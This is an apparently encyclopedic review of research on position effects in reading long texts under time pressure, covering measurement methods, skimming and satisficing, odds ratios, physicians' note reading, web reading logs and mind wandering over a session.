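# Position effects in how people read and weigh long documents under load

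## What position effects are and how they are measured

A position effect occurs when a passage's position, rather than its content, changes how people read, remember, weigh or check it. Psychologists have known of these effects since the nineteenth century, when Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for lists and found that his recall of an item depended on its place in the list. Later researchers looked for them in prose, evidence and computer code.

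Suppose a reviewer has twenty minutes to read a forty-page report that contains one wrong figure. There is a position effect if the reviewer is more likely to catch the error when it is on page 2 than when it is on page 38, and nothing else differs.

### Four outcomes

The claim that page 38 gets less attention could refer to any of four outcomes: how long the reviewer spends on the page, how much of it the reviewer can later remember, how heavily it counts in the verdict on the report, and whether the reviewer notices the error. A page can rank high on one of these and low on another. One reviewer may spend three minutes on page 2 and remember it well the next day, yet miss the wrong figure on it. Another may catch the figure on page 38 and make a note of it, but leave the report's grade unchanged.

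Reading time is the easiest of the four to record. If a text appears one page at a time, software can log every click between pages. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) used this method with magazine articles of about 3,000 words, split over eleven pages, and divided the time on each page by its word count to correct for page length. An eye tracker, a camera that follows the reader's gaze, gives more detail by recording fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Researchers add these up in two ways. First-pass time runs from the first fixation in a region until the gaze leaves it, and total time also includes every later return, but neither measures whether the reader understood the words.

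Memory tests come in two main forms. In free recall, people write down whatever they remember. Freebody and Anderson (1981), in *Serial Position and Rated Importance in the Recall of Text*, divided school passages into separate ideas and gave pupils credit for each idea whose gist they recalled. They recorded each idea's position as a percentile so that they could pool passages of different lengths. In a recognition test, people judge whether given statements fit the text. Duggan and Payne mixed true statements with altered, false ones, because otherwise a reader who answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score. Their measure, d′, compares how often people answer "true" to true statements with how often they answer "true" to false ones. This mattered in one of their experiments, where people who had skimmed a text were more inclined to answer "true" than people who had read half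 of it properly.

How much weight readers give a passage in a judgement is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. One person's rating can't show the effect of order, so researchers give two groups the same evidence in different orders and ask both for a rating, such as the quality of a proposal from 1 to 10. If the group that read the favourable evidence first gives the higher rating, early evidence weighed more.

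Researchers measure whether people notice mistakes by planting known ones, called seeded errors, in a text. The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that reviewers find. Researchers also have to decide what counts as finding an error. In an experiment on code review, where programmers check each other's changes, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022, *First Come First Served*) counted a remark only if it was near the defect and clearly described it.

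Outside the laboratory, nobody knows where all the errors are, so researchers use records of reviewers' activity, such as comments. Files that appear late in a code review get fewer comments. But Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) point out in *Does Order Matter?* that a file may have no comments because it is correct, because someone checked it and had nothing to add, or because everyone overlooked it. Comment counts are therefore a rough measure of where reviewers were active and a worse measure of what they missed.

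### Primacy, recency and load

Primacy is better performance on the items that come first, and recency is better performance on those that come last, on whatever measure the researcher chose. A serial position curve plots performance, usually recall, against an item's place in the sequence. For word lists, the curve is high at both ends. *Serial Position Effect* (Troyer, 2017) illustrates this with a nine-word list from which people recall about 70% of the first three words, 40% of the middle three and 60% of the last three. A curve for reading time or caught errors may have a different shape.

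A position curve does not show what causes it. One common explanation for a falling curve is attention decrement, the tendency to attend less to items that come later in a sequence, but the curve alone does not prove this hypothesis.

Load is demand that exceeds what a reader can give. Its four sources are too little time, too much text, a second task, and fatigue. The reviewer with forty pages is short of time. At 300 words a page, the reviewer would have to read 600 words a minute to finish the report, the same pace that Duggan and Payne's time limits would have required of anyone who tried to read a whole article. They put normal reading speed at about 225 words a minute, citing earlier work by Masson.

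Too much text can also cause trouble, even without a fixed deadline. Rahman and colleagues studied pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to the main code. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file drew a comment fell by about 8.7%. This is a correlation, and large pull requests differ from small ones in more than size.

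A second task, such as answering messages, leaves readers with less mental capacity for every page it interrupts. Fatigue is harder to separate from position because it builds up over a session, so readers are normally more tired by the time they reach the late pages. An experimenter who wants to distinguish the two effects has to tire some people before they start reading.

### Three things easily mistaken for a position effect

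Writers put important material first, and Duggan and Payne note that style guides tell them to. Freebody and Anderson describe an argument, going back to Meyer and McConkie in 1973, that writers place higher-level information at the beginnings and ends of passages, as introductions and conclusions, and that people remember it because it is higher-level, not because of where it appears. If page 2 of the forty-page report holds the main finding and page 38 a table of sampling dates, better memory for page 2 is not evidence of a position effect. To separate importance from position, Freebody and Anderson had other pupils rate the importance of each idea. In their eight short passages, importance was almost unrelated to position, and each predicted recall separately. That result may not hold for a business report with an executive summary, which is a different kind of text.

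Readers also run out of time. At 225 words a minute, a reviewer who reads every word from page 1 will be on page 15 when the twenty minutes are up, and will never see an error on page 20 or page 38. Skimming only partly solves this. Duggan and Payne's skimmers visited about nine of the eleven pages on average, and nearly all went through them in order.

An average over all readers doesn't distinguish those who missed an error on a page they read from those who never reached the page. Suppose ten people review a report with an error on page 2, and five find it. Another ten review it with the error on page 38, but four stop before that page, and three of the remaining six find the error. The catch rate drops from 50% to 30%, but among those who reached the page it is 50% in both cases. An error missed because a reader stopped early matters just as much to whoever relies on the review, but the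 remedy is more time or a different reading order. Urging people to concentrate near the end would not help.

Finally, position effects can be confused with the effects of difficulty and length, since late passages are often harder or longer than early ones. In *The Entropy Rate Principle as a Predictor of Processing Effort*, Keller used a language model to measure how predictable the words of each sentence in *Wall Street Journal* articles were without the rest of the article. Later sentences were less predictable, as Genzel and Charniak had reported in 2002 and *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) replicated. The correlation with position was slight for single sentences (never above 0.09), and longer sentences tended to come earlier. In a separate set of newspaper articles, which people read in full, Keller found no relation between position and reading effort. Late text may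 then be harder mainly for readers who have missed what came before, as skimmers do.

Code review tools usually list files in alphabetical order, and test files tend both to come last and to get fewer comments, as Fregnan and colleagues note. Simply counting comments by position would therefore make reviewers' lower interest in test files look like an effect of position.

### Moving the same passage

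The cleanest way to measure a position effect is to keep a passage the same and change only where it appears. For example, half of the reviewers, chosen at random, get a report with a wrong figure on page 2, and the other half get it on page 38. The wording, the importance of the figure and the difficulty of spotting the error are the same in both versions. Because reviewers are assigned at random, fast or expert reviewers should not be systematically concentrated in one group. Any difference in catch rate beyond what chance would produce must then come from the change in position.

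Fregnan and colleagues used this design with two defects in two files. One group saw one defect in the first file and the other in the last, and the other group saw the two files swapped. Each defect is compared only with itself in the other position, so it does not matter if one is easier to find. The researchers also kept the files to nearly the same length, made sure that neither depended on the other, and renamed them so that both orders looked alphabetical.

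A passage from page 38 may rely on a definition from page 12, so it would be harder to follow if moved to page 2. Experimenters therefore choose passages that stand on their own. This is a weakness of the method, because such passages are not typical of a long argument.

Moving the passage does not by itself account for readers running out of time. Reviewers who stop at page 30 will miss an error on page 38 even if the researchers assigned its position at random. To distinguish reviewers who never reached the error from those who read that page carelessly, researchers need to record which pages each person opened or control the time per page. Excluding everyone who didn't finish would bias the comparison, since those who finish may be faster or less careful readers.

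Swapping what comes first with what comes last also compares only the two ends of a document, not the pages between them, such as page 20. It would miss a dip in the middle like the one in the curve for word lists.

Many researchers cannot move material to different positions and have to use weaker methods. Duggan and Payne balanced their materials so that the first and second halves of paragraphs held equal numbers of important and unimportant test statements. Freebody and Anderson adjusted for importance statistically. Rahman and colleagues analyzed 330,343 past pull requests, in which files were listed alphabetically. A sample of that size gives very precise averages, but it cannot show what would have happened if the same file had appeared in another position.

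### Reading an odds ratio

Studies of caught errors often report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose twenty reviewers read a document with an error on page 2, and another twenty read it with the error on page 38.

| Place of the error | Found it | Missed it | Probability of finding it | Odds of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 2 | 16 | 4 | 16/20 = 80% | 16/4 = 4 |
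| Page 38 | 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 50% | 10/10 = 1 |

The probability of finding the error is the number of reviewers who found it divided by the total number of reviewers. The odds are the number who found it divided by the number who missed it. The probability falls from 80% on page 2 to 50% on page 38, which is a drop of 30 percentage points, or 37.5% in relative terms. The odds fall from 4 to 1, so the odds ratio for page 38 against page 2 is 0.25, and a paper would report "75% lower odds" of finding the late error. Equivalently, the odds are four times as high on page 2, but a reviewer is only 1.6 times as likely to find the error there.

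The odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. With 2 finds in 100 against 1 in 100, the odds ratio is 2.02 and the ratio of probabilities is 2. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, consider it safe to read one as the other when the outcome occurs less than about 10% of the time, and show that the overstatement grows as the odds ratio moves away from 1. Researchers still use odds ratios, largely because logistic regression, the usual method for adjusting a yes-or-no outcome for factors such as experience, produces them.

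An odds ratio can also describe the change at each step on a scale, and the ratios for successive steps are multiplied together. Rahman and colleagues report that the odds of a comment fall by 8.7% per file, which is an odds ratio of 0.913. If that ratio holds at every step, the odds ten files later are about 40% of what they were.

Even professionals often misread odds ratios. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a survey of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, 26% of which treated odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. Research on position effects contains the same mistake. Fregnan and colleagues reported that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding one of the two defects when it came last, and Rahman and colleagues restate this as a defect "64% more likely" to be found when it comes first. In the raw counts, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the defect when it came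 first and 18 of 50 (36%) found it when it came last, so it was about 69% more likely to be found when it came first. The restated figure is close to this only by coincidence.

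## Which parts of a long text get reading time when time is short

Readers who don't have time to finish a document have to choose what to leave out before they know what it says. In laboratory experiments, most people go through the pages in order but spend more time on the beginnings of pages and paragraphs than on the ends. This falls between reading normally until time runs out and reading every line faster.

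### Satisficing

One explanation for this behaviour is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon described it in 1956 for decisions such as whether to accept an offer on a house. Will Reader and Stephen Payne applied the idea to reading in 2007. They drew on information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals that feed in one patch until food gets scarce and then move to another.

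For a reader, a patch is a stretch of text such as a paragraph. The reader starts at the beginning and keeps a rough sense of how quickly the text is providing useful information. When that rate drops below the lowest rate that makes it worth going on, the reader skips the rest of the paragraph and starts the next one. The reader never compares paragraphs with each other or looks ahead for the best ones.

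In a hypothetical report of ten paragraphs, each paragraph has four sentences worth 10, 7, 4 and 2 points to the reader, in that order. The reader can only find out what a sentence is worth by reading it, and moves to the next paragraph after reading one worth less than a set threshold. With a threshold of 5, the reader stops after the third sentence, which is worth 4. If the reader has less time and raises the threshold to 8, they stop after the second sentence, which is worth 7, and so read only the opening of each paragraph.

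| Way of reading the invented report | Sentences read | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 | 230 |
| Threshold of 5 | 30 | 210 |
| Threshold of 8 | 20 | 170 |
| First five paragraphs in full | 20 | 115 |
| Last two sentences of every paragraph | 20 | 60 |

The reader with a threshold of 8 reads half of the sentences and gets 74% of the points. Someone who reads only the first five paragraphs in full gets 50% for the same amount of reading. But this advantage depends on the order of the sentences. If the sentences in each paragraph were worth 2, 4, 7 and 10 points, in that order, a reader with either threshold would leave every paragraph after the first sentence and get 20 points from the whole report. Duggan and Payne point out that satisficing works only if some paragraphs are worth more than others and paragraphs that begin well are more likely to be important.

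The theory is incomplete because nobody knows how readers measure the information they are gaining or how they divide a text into patches. Duggan and Payne think the paragraph is a plausible patch because it usually has one topic and its beginning is easy to spot. In an experiment they ran with Hansjörg Neth, people made words from sets of letters and could switch to another set whenever they liked. Most of the switches fit a simple rule in which a person's estimate of a set goes up with every word found and goes down as time passes without a new one. Readers may do something similar, although new ideas are much harder to count than new words.

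### Skimming compared with reading half

Duggan and Payne's 2009 experiments tested whether readers benefit from choosing what to skip. In the first, 32 students at the University of Manchester each skimmed one article and read half of another. The articles, adapted from *Scientific American*, were about hypnosis (3,134 words) and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (3,252 words). Each of the eleven pages had its own topic and heading. For either task, students had 313 seconds for the hypnosis article and 325 for the other. Those reading half could open only the first or second half of the article and were told to read straight through at their normal speed. All students then judged 54 statements about the whole article. The statements covered important ideas, minor details and inferences that a reader could draw from the text.

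Students did better on the important ideas after skimming than after reading half the article. Their d′, which measures how well people tell true statements from false ones, was 1.67 after skimming and 1.13 after reading half. Skimmers accepted more of the true statements about important ideas (83% against 67%) and almost the same share of the false ones (28% against 29%). The differences in d′ for minor details (0.92 against 0.86) and inferences (1.38 against 1.21) were not statistically significant. When shown a sentence from the article, students picked the right page about a quarter of the time, whichever way they had read.

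This comparison favored skimming, because the students who read half of an article never saw the other half, where about half of the statements came from. The second experiment used a tougher comparison. Another 32 students skimmed one article and saw only the first or second half of every paragraph in the other, with rows of X's covering the rest. Skimming had no significant advantage on any type of statement.

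Duggan and Payne also expected the first halves of paragraphs to be more useful than the second halves, but they found no support for that. In the invented report, the first halves are worth nearly three times as much. The real articles were evidently different, at least as far as the test could measure. The researchers had balanced the important test statements between the two halves, which removed any advantage the first halves might have had.

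Two further experiments, with 32 students each, presented the articles as small websites with a home page, four topics and further pages below them. In one version, readers could only move up and down the hierarchy, so they had to go back through the home page to change topics. In the other, links also connected the pages within a topic and led on to the next topic. Skimmers opened about nine of the eleven pages on both sites, but skimming improved memory for important ideas only on the site with more links. On the site with fewer links, skimmers returned to already opened pages an average of about seven times, compared with once in the first experiment. Duggan and Payne conclude that the effort of navigating impaired the skimmers' learning.

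The results for important ideas in all four experiments were:

| What students read instead of skimming | d′ after skimming | d′ after the other way of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the article | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| First half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Half of the topics, site with fewer links | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Half of the topics, site with more links | 1.44 | 1.05 |

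Skimming a whole article was better than reading one continuous half of it, but not reliably better than reading half of every paragraph. Most of the benefit of skimming may therefore come from spreading the reading over the whole text, which is how Duggan and Payne interpret their second experiment. A reader who is bad at spotting important sentences could get the same benefit by reading part of every paragraph.

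In the first experiment, skimmers were more likely to answer "true" even when a statement was false. They accepted 40% of false statements about minor details, compared with 32% for people who had read half the text. Someone who has skimmed a report may therefore believe that it supports a claim when it contradicts it. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers don't realise how incomplete their picture of the text is.

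Skimmers may also have been more inclined to answer "true" than students who read half of an article because the half-readers knew they had missed the rest and had good reason to be cautious about unfamiliar statements. In the second experiment, skimmers were no more inclined to answer "true" than the comparison readers, who saw part of nearly every page. The difference returned on the website with fewer links, where the comparison readers again knew that whole topics were missing, but it was not significant on the site with more links.

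### Why later pages get less time

In all four experiments, skimmers spent more time per word on early pages than on late ones. The second experiment also tracked eye movements, with usable data for 28 students. Within a page, these students looked longer at paragraphs near the top than at those further down, and within a paragraph, they looked longer at the first half than at the second. The difference between halves appeared in the first, second and third paragraphs on the page.

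First-pass times were only 3.7 milliseconds per word for the first halves of paragraphs and 1.3 for the second halves, while the time limit allowed about 100 milliseconds per word overall. Students apparently glanced across the whole page first and did nearly all of their reading afterward.

A time limit can reduce reading time on the last pages even if nobody skims. In the first experiment, the students who read half of an article at normal speed also spent less time per word on their last page than on their first. At 225 words a minute, they would have read about 1,200 of their roughly 1,600 words before the text disappeared.

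Running out of time doesn't explain why the students neglected the second halves of paragraphs throughout the article, though, because it would cut short only the last paragraph each student read. The eye-tracking results are therefore better evidence of satisficing than the times per page.

In its simple form, satisficing doesn't predict a decline from page to page. A reader of the invented report who keeps to one threshold treats the tenth paragraph like the first. Duggan and Payne suggest additions to the theory that would predict a decline. Later pages may repeat more of what the reader already knows. Writers may put the more important material first. Or readers may judge a text at several levels at once, so that a dull paragraph makes them less patient with the rest of the page and the article. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because every participant got the text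 in the same order.

Reading time per word also did not always decline. Students who saw only the first halves of paragraphs spent 278 milliseconds per word on the first three pages of the hypnosis article and 103 on the last three. On the ADHD article, the figures were 178 and 189. This is weak evidence, with eight students per article, but it suggests that the text affects how readers distribute their time even under an equally strict limit.

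Meschino's doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Studying Journal Articles under Time Pressure*, comes closer to separating position from content. Meschino tracked students' eyes while they studied two five-page articles on cognitive psychology for a test. Some had two minutes and others had unlimited time. Both groups read less and skimmed more as they went on, and spent the most time per word on the abstract, the summary at the top of the article. So attention to later sections can decline even without a deadline.

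Meschino then gave some students the articles without an abstract, to find out whether people looked at abstracts because they were summaries or because they came first. Position seemed to be the reason, so removing the abstract would mostly shift the extra time to whatever section came first. The summary also changed what people read next.

Reading time is only an upper limit on attention, because people's minds can wander while their eyes keep moving over the words.

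### Whether skimmers find the important parts

Earlier research had found little sign that skimmers can pick out what matters. In 1982 Michael Masson published four experiments in which people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds. As reading speed went up, memory got worse by about the same amount for important statements, unimportant statements and inferences. If the faster readers had concentrated on the important parts, their memory for those parts should have suffered less. The only trace of selection Masson found was that people who had read fast took longer to judge unimportant statements, but not important ones. Duggan and Payne cite several later studies, also with short texts, that agreed with the main result.

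They raise two objections to this work. The first is that short, unstructured texts give readers little to skip and few clues about where to skip to. The second, a statistical one, is that an equal drop in d′ from two different starting points need not mean an equal loss of memory, because a step of 0.2 may not represent the same amount of memory everywhere on the scale. The starting points did differ in one of Masson's experiments, where people reading at normal speed had a d′ of about 2.2 for important statements and 1.8 for unimportant ones.

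Both sets of results can be right, since Masson compared fast and slow reading of the same text, while Duggan and Payne compared skimming a whole text with reading part of it. A skimmer who sampled every page evenly, with no idea of what was important, would lose important and unimportant information at a similar rate, as Masson found, but would still come across more of the main ideas than someone who saw only five of the eleven pages. Main ideas also tend to recur in a text, whereas a detail usually appears once, which could be why skimming the whole article helped with main ideas and not with details.

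*Skim reading by satisficing* (Duggan and Payne, 2011) provides some more direct evidence that skimmers can choose well. It reanalyzed eye-movement data from Duggan and Payne's earlier experiment and found that readers did direct attention to the most important information, which improved their test results. Because the data came from the same experiment, this finding does not independently confirm the earlier one.

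For *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* (2022), Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues had 50 people rate the importance of every sentence in forty Wikipedia passages on a scale from 1 to 5. Other people then read or skimmed the passages while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Readers spent longer on sentences with higher ratings, but the ratings made less difference when people skimmed. Jayes and colleagues suggest that skimmers are less able to work out which sentences are important. However, the passages were only 118 to 162 words long, so Duggan and Payne's objection to short texts also applies.

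Sentences near the top of a passage got higher ratings, and the average rating fell by about a quarter of a point with each step down the page. The researchers did not move the sentences around, so the early ones may have been more important. Sentences with hyperlinks also got higher ratings, and the links made the most difference near the bottom of the page. A visible marker may therefore partly make up for a late position, whether or not the sentence is important.

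Skimmers can probably pick out important sentences to some extent, but these experiments give a reviewer no reason to rely on it. A satisficing reader would tend to skip an important sentence halfway down a dull paragraph on page 30.

### Choosing among several documents

Reader and Payne (2007) studied how people divide limited time among several documents. They gave readers 15 minutes with four texts on the human heart, each about 1,500 words long. The easiest came from a children's book and the hardest from a medical school textbook, but readers had to open them to find out how difficult they were. People who already knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts. Most readers satisficed, going from one text to the next without first comparing them. In a second experiment, readers also got a short summary of each text, and most of them sampled instead, looking briefly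 at the texts and then choosing which to study.

In *Adaptive browsing*, Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) gave 64 students four or eight texts on the heart to study for a multiple-choice test. Half had 15 minutes and the rest had 30 to 45. Those with less time spent a larger share of it on the easier texts. The order of the texts in the menu varied between students, so this preference did not simply come from easy texts being listed first. Students usually made their longest visit to a text when they first opened it. That fits satisficing, because someone who was sampling would first look at every text briefly and return later to the best ones.

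This preference also depended on the purpose of the reading. In a second experiment, readers who expected harder questions shifted their time towards harder texts. Reader and Payne's earlier study does not fit this pattern, because people with only 7 minutes favoured the easiest text less than people with 15. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that 7 minutes was too short for any preference to develop. Reading all four texts in that time would have required more than 850 words a minute.

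If readers behave the same way within a single document, they give difficult passages less attention when time is short, wherever those passages appear. A dense technical section on page 3 could then get less time than an easy one on page 20. None of these experiments tested that directly.

### Readers who know where to look

More experienced readers are less likely to follow the order of the text. Meschino compared junior undergraduates, senior undergraduates and graduate students as they studied journal articles under time pressure. The less advanced students mostly skimmed from beginning to end. With more education, students increasingly went directly to particular sections. Journal articles have a standard structure, so someone who has read many of them knows roughly what each section will contain before reading it.

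Doctors reading patients' notes are a stronger case, because the section they care about most usually comes near the end. A progress note traditionally starts with the patient's own account, followed by objective data such as test results, and then the doctor's assessment and treatment plan. In *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) tracked the eyes of ten hospital physicians as each read three notes. The physicians spent the most time on the "Impression and Plan" section and read it very slowly. They went quickly through medications, vital signs and laboratory results, even when those sections were longer.

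The physicians then gave a simulated verbal handoff, a summary for the colleague who takes over the patient. Only 9% of its content came from outside "Impression and Plan". That section draws on the rest of the note, so it would contain much of what belongs in a handoff. Still, these doctors hardly looked at the medication list, for reasons other than its position, and could have missed a wrong dose there.

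*Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019) tested the effect of rearranging the notes, which Brown and colleagues did not do. Twenty-three young doctors read four patient cases with nine notes each, and the order of the sections changed from case to case. They finished a case about a minute sooner when the assessment and plan came first than when the notes followed the traditional order. They were slowest when the order varied from note to note, taking 1.9 minutes longer than with the assessment and plan first. Scrolling took up about 39% of their reading time whatever the order. The researchers measured time and perceived workload, so the doctors may have missed something when they read faster.

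When the researchers asked 22 of the doctors how they usually read a single note, 14 mentioned starting with the patient's account and only 6 with the assessment and plan. This is consistent with the eye tracking, since a doctor can start at the top and still spend most of the time at the bottom. Reading order is therefore a poor guide to how much time each section gets.

### Web pages and reading logs

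The best-known claim about position in web reading is the F-shaped pattern, which the Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, described in 2006 from eye-tracking data. In this pattern, a reader's gaze moves across the top of the text, then across a shorter stretch a little lower, and then down the left side. The first lines therefore get more fixations than later lines, and the first few words of each line get more than the rest.

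NN/g has since qualified its claim about the F-shape in a later article that describes other reading patterns. In one, people read headings and skip the text under them. In another, they search for something specific, such as a number or an address. Very motivated people may read almost everything. According to NN/g, the F-shape appears when the text has little or no formatting, the reader wants to be quick, and the reader is not interested enough to read every word. Headings, bold type and lists can prevent it by drawing attention to other parts of the text.

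Duggan and Payne did not find an F-shape in their eye-tracking experiment, even though their students were reading in a hurry. They suggest that web users are often sampling pages to see whether anything interests them, while their students were trying to learn a whole article for a test. Someone reviewing a long report is more like the students, so the F-shape is less relevant to reviewers than its fame suggests, except perhaps when the text is dense and unformatted.

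Chartbeat, a company that sells web analytics to publishers, distinguishes between how many visitors see a part of a page and how long they keep it on screen. More visitors see the area just above the fold (the lowest part visible without scrolling) than any other part of the page. But one part of the page stays in view nearly three times as long as the very top.

A passage that fewer people see can still get more total viewing time. In an invented example, 90 of 100 visitors see the top of a page for 4 seconds each, and 50 scroll down to a later passage and keep it in view for 12 seconds each. The top gets 360 seconds of viewing in total and the later passage gets 600, even though 40 fewer people saw it. The total may matter most for advertising, but for a review by one person, it matters more whether that person reached the passage at all. A passage can also be on the screen without anyone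 reading it.

Website logs cover far more readers than laboratory studies do, but in less detail. *Navigating Knowledge*, a 2025 review of research on how people use Wikipedia, reports that readers prefer links near the top of the page.

Most of the logged reading sessions in *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) consist of a single page. Clicks near the top of a page may partly reflect people following an early link and leaving before they read any further. Editors may also put the most useful links there.

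*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from Asta, a set of AI research tools that can write reports in sections that users click to open. Users opened the second section most often, because many skipped the introduction. They opened each later section less often than the one before it. The last section a user opened was typically somewhere between the second and the fifth.

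These counts are totals across all reports, and a short report has no eighth section to open, so part of the decline may only reflect report length. The logs also do not record whether anyone read a section after opening it. Users often went back to the introduction, whichever section they had just opened, rather than simply working down the report.

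## How attention lapses as reading goes on

Suppose two people review the forty-page report and both miss a wrong figure on page 20. The first skipped the page to save time, but knows it is unread and can go back to it. The second spent a full minute on the page while planning dinner. She believes she has read it, and a record of her page times would not show that her attention had lapsed.

The second reviewer's mind was wandering while her eyes kept moving over the text. D'Mello and Mills (2021) estimate in *Mind wandering during reading* that people's minds wander for roughly 20% to 30% of the time they spend reading. The text often triggers this wandering. In one study they describe, a passage about water reminded a reader of a beach near home, then of a high-school job there, and then of someone the reader used to like.

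### Eyes on the page

Eye movements change a little during a lapse in attention. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, combined 16 eye-tracking datasets to compare moments when readers' minds were wandering with moments when they were following the text. During lapses, readers skipped slightly more words and looked at each word fewer times. The drop in looks per word was large on average, but it came from only four datasets, which varied widely.

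Reading time did not change reliably when readers' minds wandered. In the only three datasets that included total time for a whole sentence or passage, they took about 0.23 standard deviations longer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 shorter to 0.52 longer. Three datasets are too few to rule out a real difference. Nothing here suggests that lapses make people rush, though, so a long time on a page could mean either careful reading or mind wandering.

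Mézière and colleagues then looked more closely at 56 Finnish speakers who had spent about two hours reading a novel. Attentive readers tend to skip short, common words and look at long, rare ones. When the participants' minds wandered, that difference shrank, and they were less likely to go back to a long word they had skipped. In a technical report, long, rare words are often the ones that most need checking.

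Eye trackers detect lapses in attention imperfectly, and a log of page times contains far less information than gaze data. In a series of studies by Bixler and D'Mello, programs that used gaze data to identify mind-wandering were right between 59% and 74% of the time.

### Asking readers where their attention is

Lapses are hard to see from outside, so researchers usually ask readers about them. With thought probes, they interrupt the reader at unpredictable moments and ask whether the reader was just thinking about the text or about something else. Researchers also have readers press a key whenever they notice that their minds have wandered. This interrupts readers less, but it misses the lapses they don't notice, which would leave a reviewer most overconfident. Thought probes can catch unnoticed lapses, but only those under way when a probe appears.

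Both methods rely on honest answers, and the wording of the question affects those answers. D'Mello and Mills cite a study in which people reported more mind-wandering when the probe said "my mind was on something other than the text" than when it said "my mind was on the text". The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than comparisons between people who answered the same question. Those comparisons seem to reflect something real, since answers to probes correlate with gaze, pupil size and test scores.

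### One sentence per screen or several

In *TL;DR*, Forrin, Mills and colleagues (2021) used probes to test whether people pay less attention to text that comes in bigger pieces. Eighty University of Waterloo students each read eight passages of about 516 words, adapted from Wikipedia, on subjects such as Pompeii and Sartre. Half of the passages appeared one sentence at a time, averaging 12.5 words per screen, and half appeared two to six sentences at a time, averaging 30 words. Students pressed the space bar to move on and could not go back.

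One probe appeared in each half of a passage. Students could answer that they were on task, mind-wandering on purpose, or mind-wandering unintentionally.

| Answer to the probe | One sentence per screen | Two to six sentences per screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering unintentionally | 19.5% | 24.1% |
| Wandering on purpose | 11.3% | 12.9% |
| Wandering, both kinds together | 30.8% | 37.0% |

The difference was statistically significant for unintentional mind-wandering but not for intentional mind-wandering. Forrin and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to long blocks of text is partly a reflex. They suggest that readers quickly judge how much effort a text will need from the amount on the screen, and give long blocks less attention without deciding to. Students rated the passages with longer sections as more difficult (4.8 versus 4.3 out of 10), although the words were the same.

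The evidence that longer sections affect only unintentional mind-wandering is weaker than it looks. Forrin and colleagues tested unintentional and intentional mind-wandering separately and did not test whether one increased more than the other. Intentional mind-wandering also rose slightly, and a larger study might have found that increase significant too.

Another possible explanation is that each press of the space bar pulled attention back to the task. A student needed about 41 screens to finish a passage one sentence at a time, but only about 17 with the longer sections. The experiment can't separate the effect of more key presses from that of seeing less text at once.

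Earlier experiments had found that people's minds wander more when they read harder passages. Forrin, Risko and Smilek (2019), in *On the relation between reading difficulty and mind-wandering*, noticed that hard passages have longer sentences, so showing them one sentence at a time also puts more words on the screen. Their first experiments indicated that this difference in length explained part of the effect of difficulty. When they then changed only the length of the sections and kept the difficulty the same, readers' minds wandered more during the longer sections.

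In one of those later experiments, students spent 179 seconds on passages in short sections and 163 seconds on passages in long ones. Forrin, Risko and Smilek suggest that a similar gap in a companion experiment arose either because short sections needed more key presses or because students found the longer sections less interesting and skimmed them. Section length probably doesn't fully explain why difficult texts make minds wander more, because other researchers have found more mind-wandering on hard texts shown a paragraph at a time.

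All of these effects depend on how much text a reader sees at once, not on its position in the document, so they don't show whether attention has lapsed by page 40 of a report. The longer sections in the 2021 experiment would fill about a tenth of a 300-word page, and a whole passage would fill less than two pages. Forrin and his collaborators also tested full pages, which are closer to ordinary reading, and found more mind-wandering with them than with single sentences or short paragraphs. But D'Mello and Mills point out that the effect disappeared when each student saw only one section length. A long section may seem demanding only to someone who has just read short ones. A reviewer whose report is all full pages has no such contrast, so the effect might not occur.

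### Decline over a session

The same experiment provides better evidence of how attention changes during reading. Within a single passage, which took about three minutes to read, unintentional mind-wandering rose from 19% at the first probe to 25% at the second, while intentional mind-wandering stayed at 12%. Forrin and colleagues suggest that the growing number of details put more demand on memory, especially since students couldn't look back.

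The increase over the whole session was much larger. Students answered four multiple-choice questions after each passage, so the session was also a 32-question test. The computer drew each student's passages at random from a pool of twelve, which means that the late passages were not systematically harder or duller than the early ones. Selected results were:

| Place of the passage in the session | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 8th |
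|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes that found the student's mind wandering | 14% | 24% | 36% | 37% | 46% |
| Questions answered correctly | 52% | 57% | 54% | 53% | 43% |
| Interest rating, out of 10 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 3.84 | 3.85 | 3.47 |

In Forrin and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of mind-wandering rose by about 28% with each passage. Unintentional mind-wandering increased from 12% on the first passage to 30% on the last. Intentional mind-wandering, in which students chose to think about other things, increased from 3% to 15%.

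The loss of comprehension was moderate. A student who guessed every answer would get about 25% right, so scores fell from 27 points above guessing on the first passage to 18 points above it on the last, a drop of a third. Oddly, scores on the sixth passage were as high as at the start, even though the rate of mind-wandering had more than doubled by then. Practice with the questions may have hidden an earlier loss. Students may also have become more willing to admit mind-wandering after being asked about it several times, in which case the true increase was smaller than the one in the table.

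Other researchers have found that minds also wander more as video lectures and many simpler laboratory tasks go on, so the increase is not limited to these passages. The cause could be fatigue, boredom or both. Students' interest fell over the session, while their ratings of difficulty did not change reliably. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who opened the report at page 38 would presumably be freshest there.

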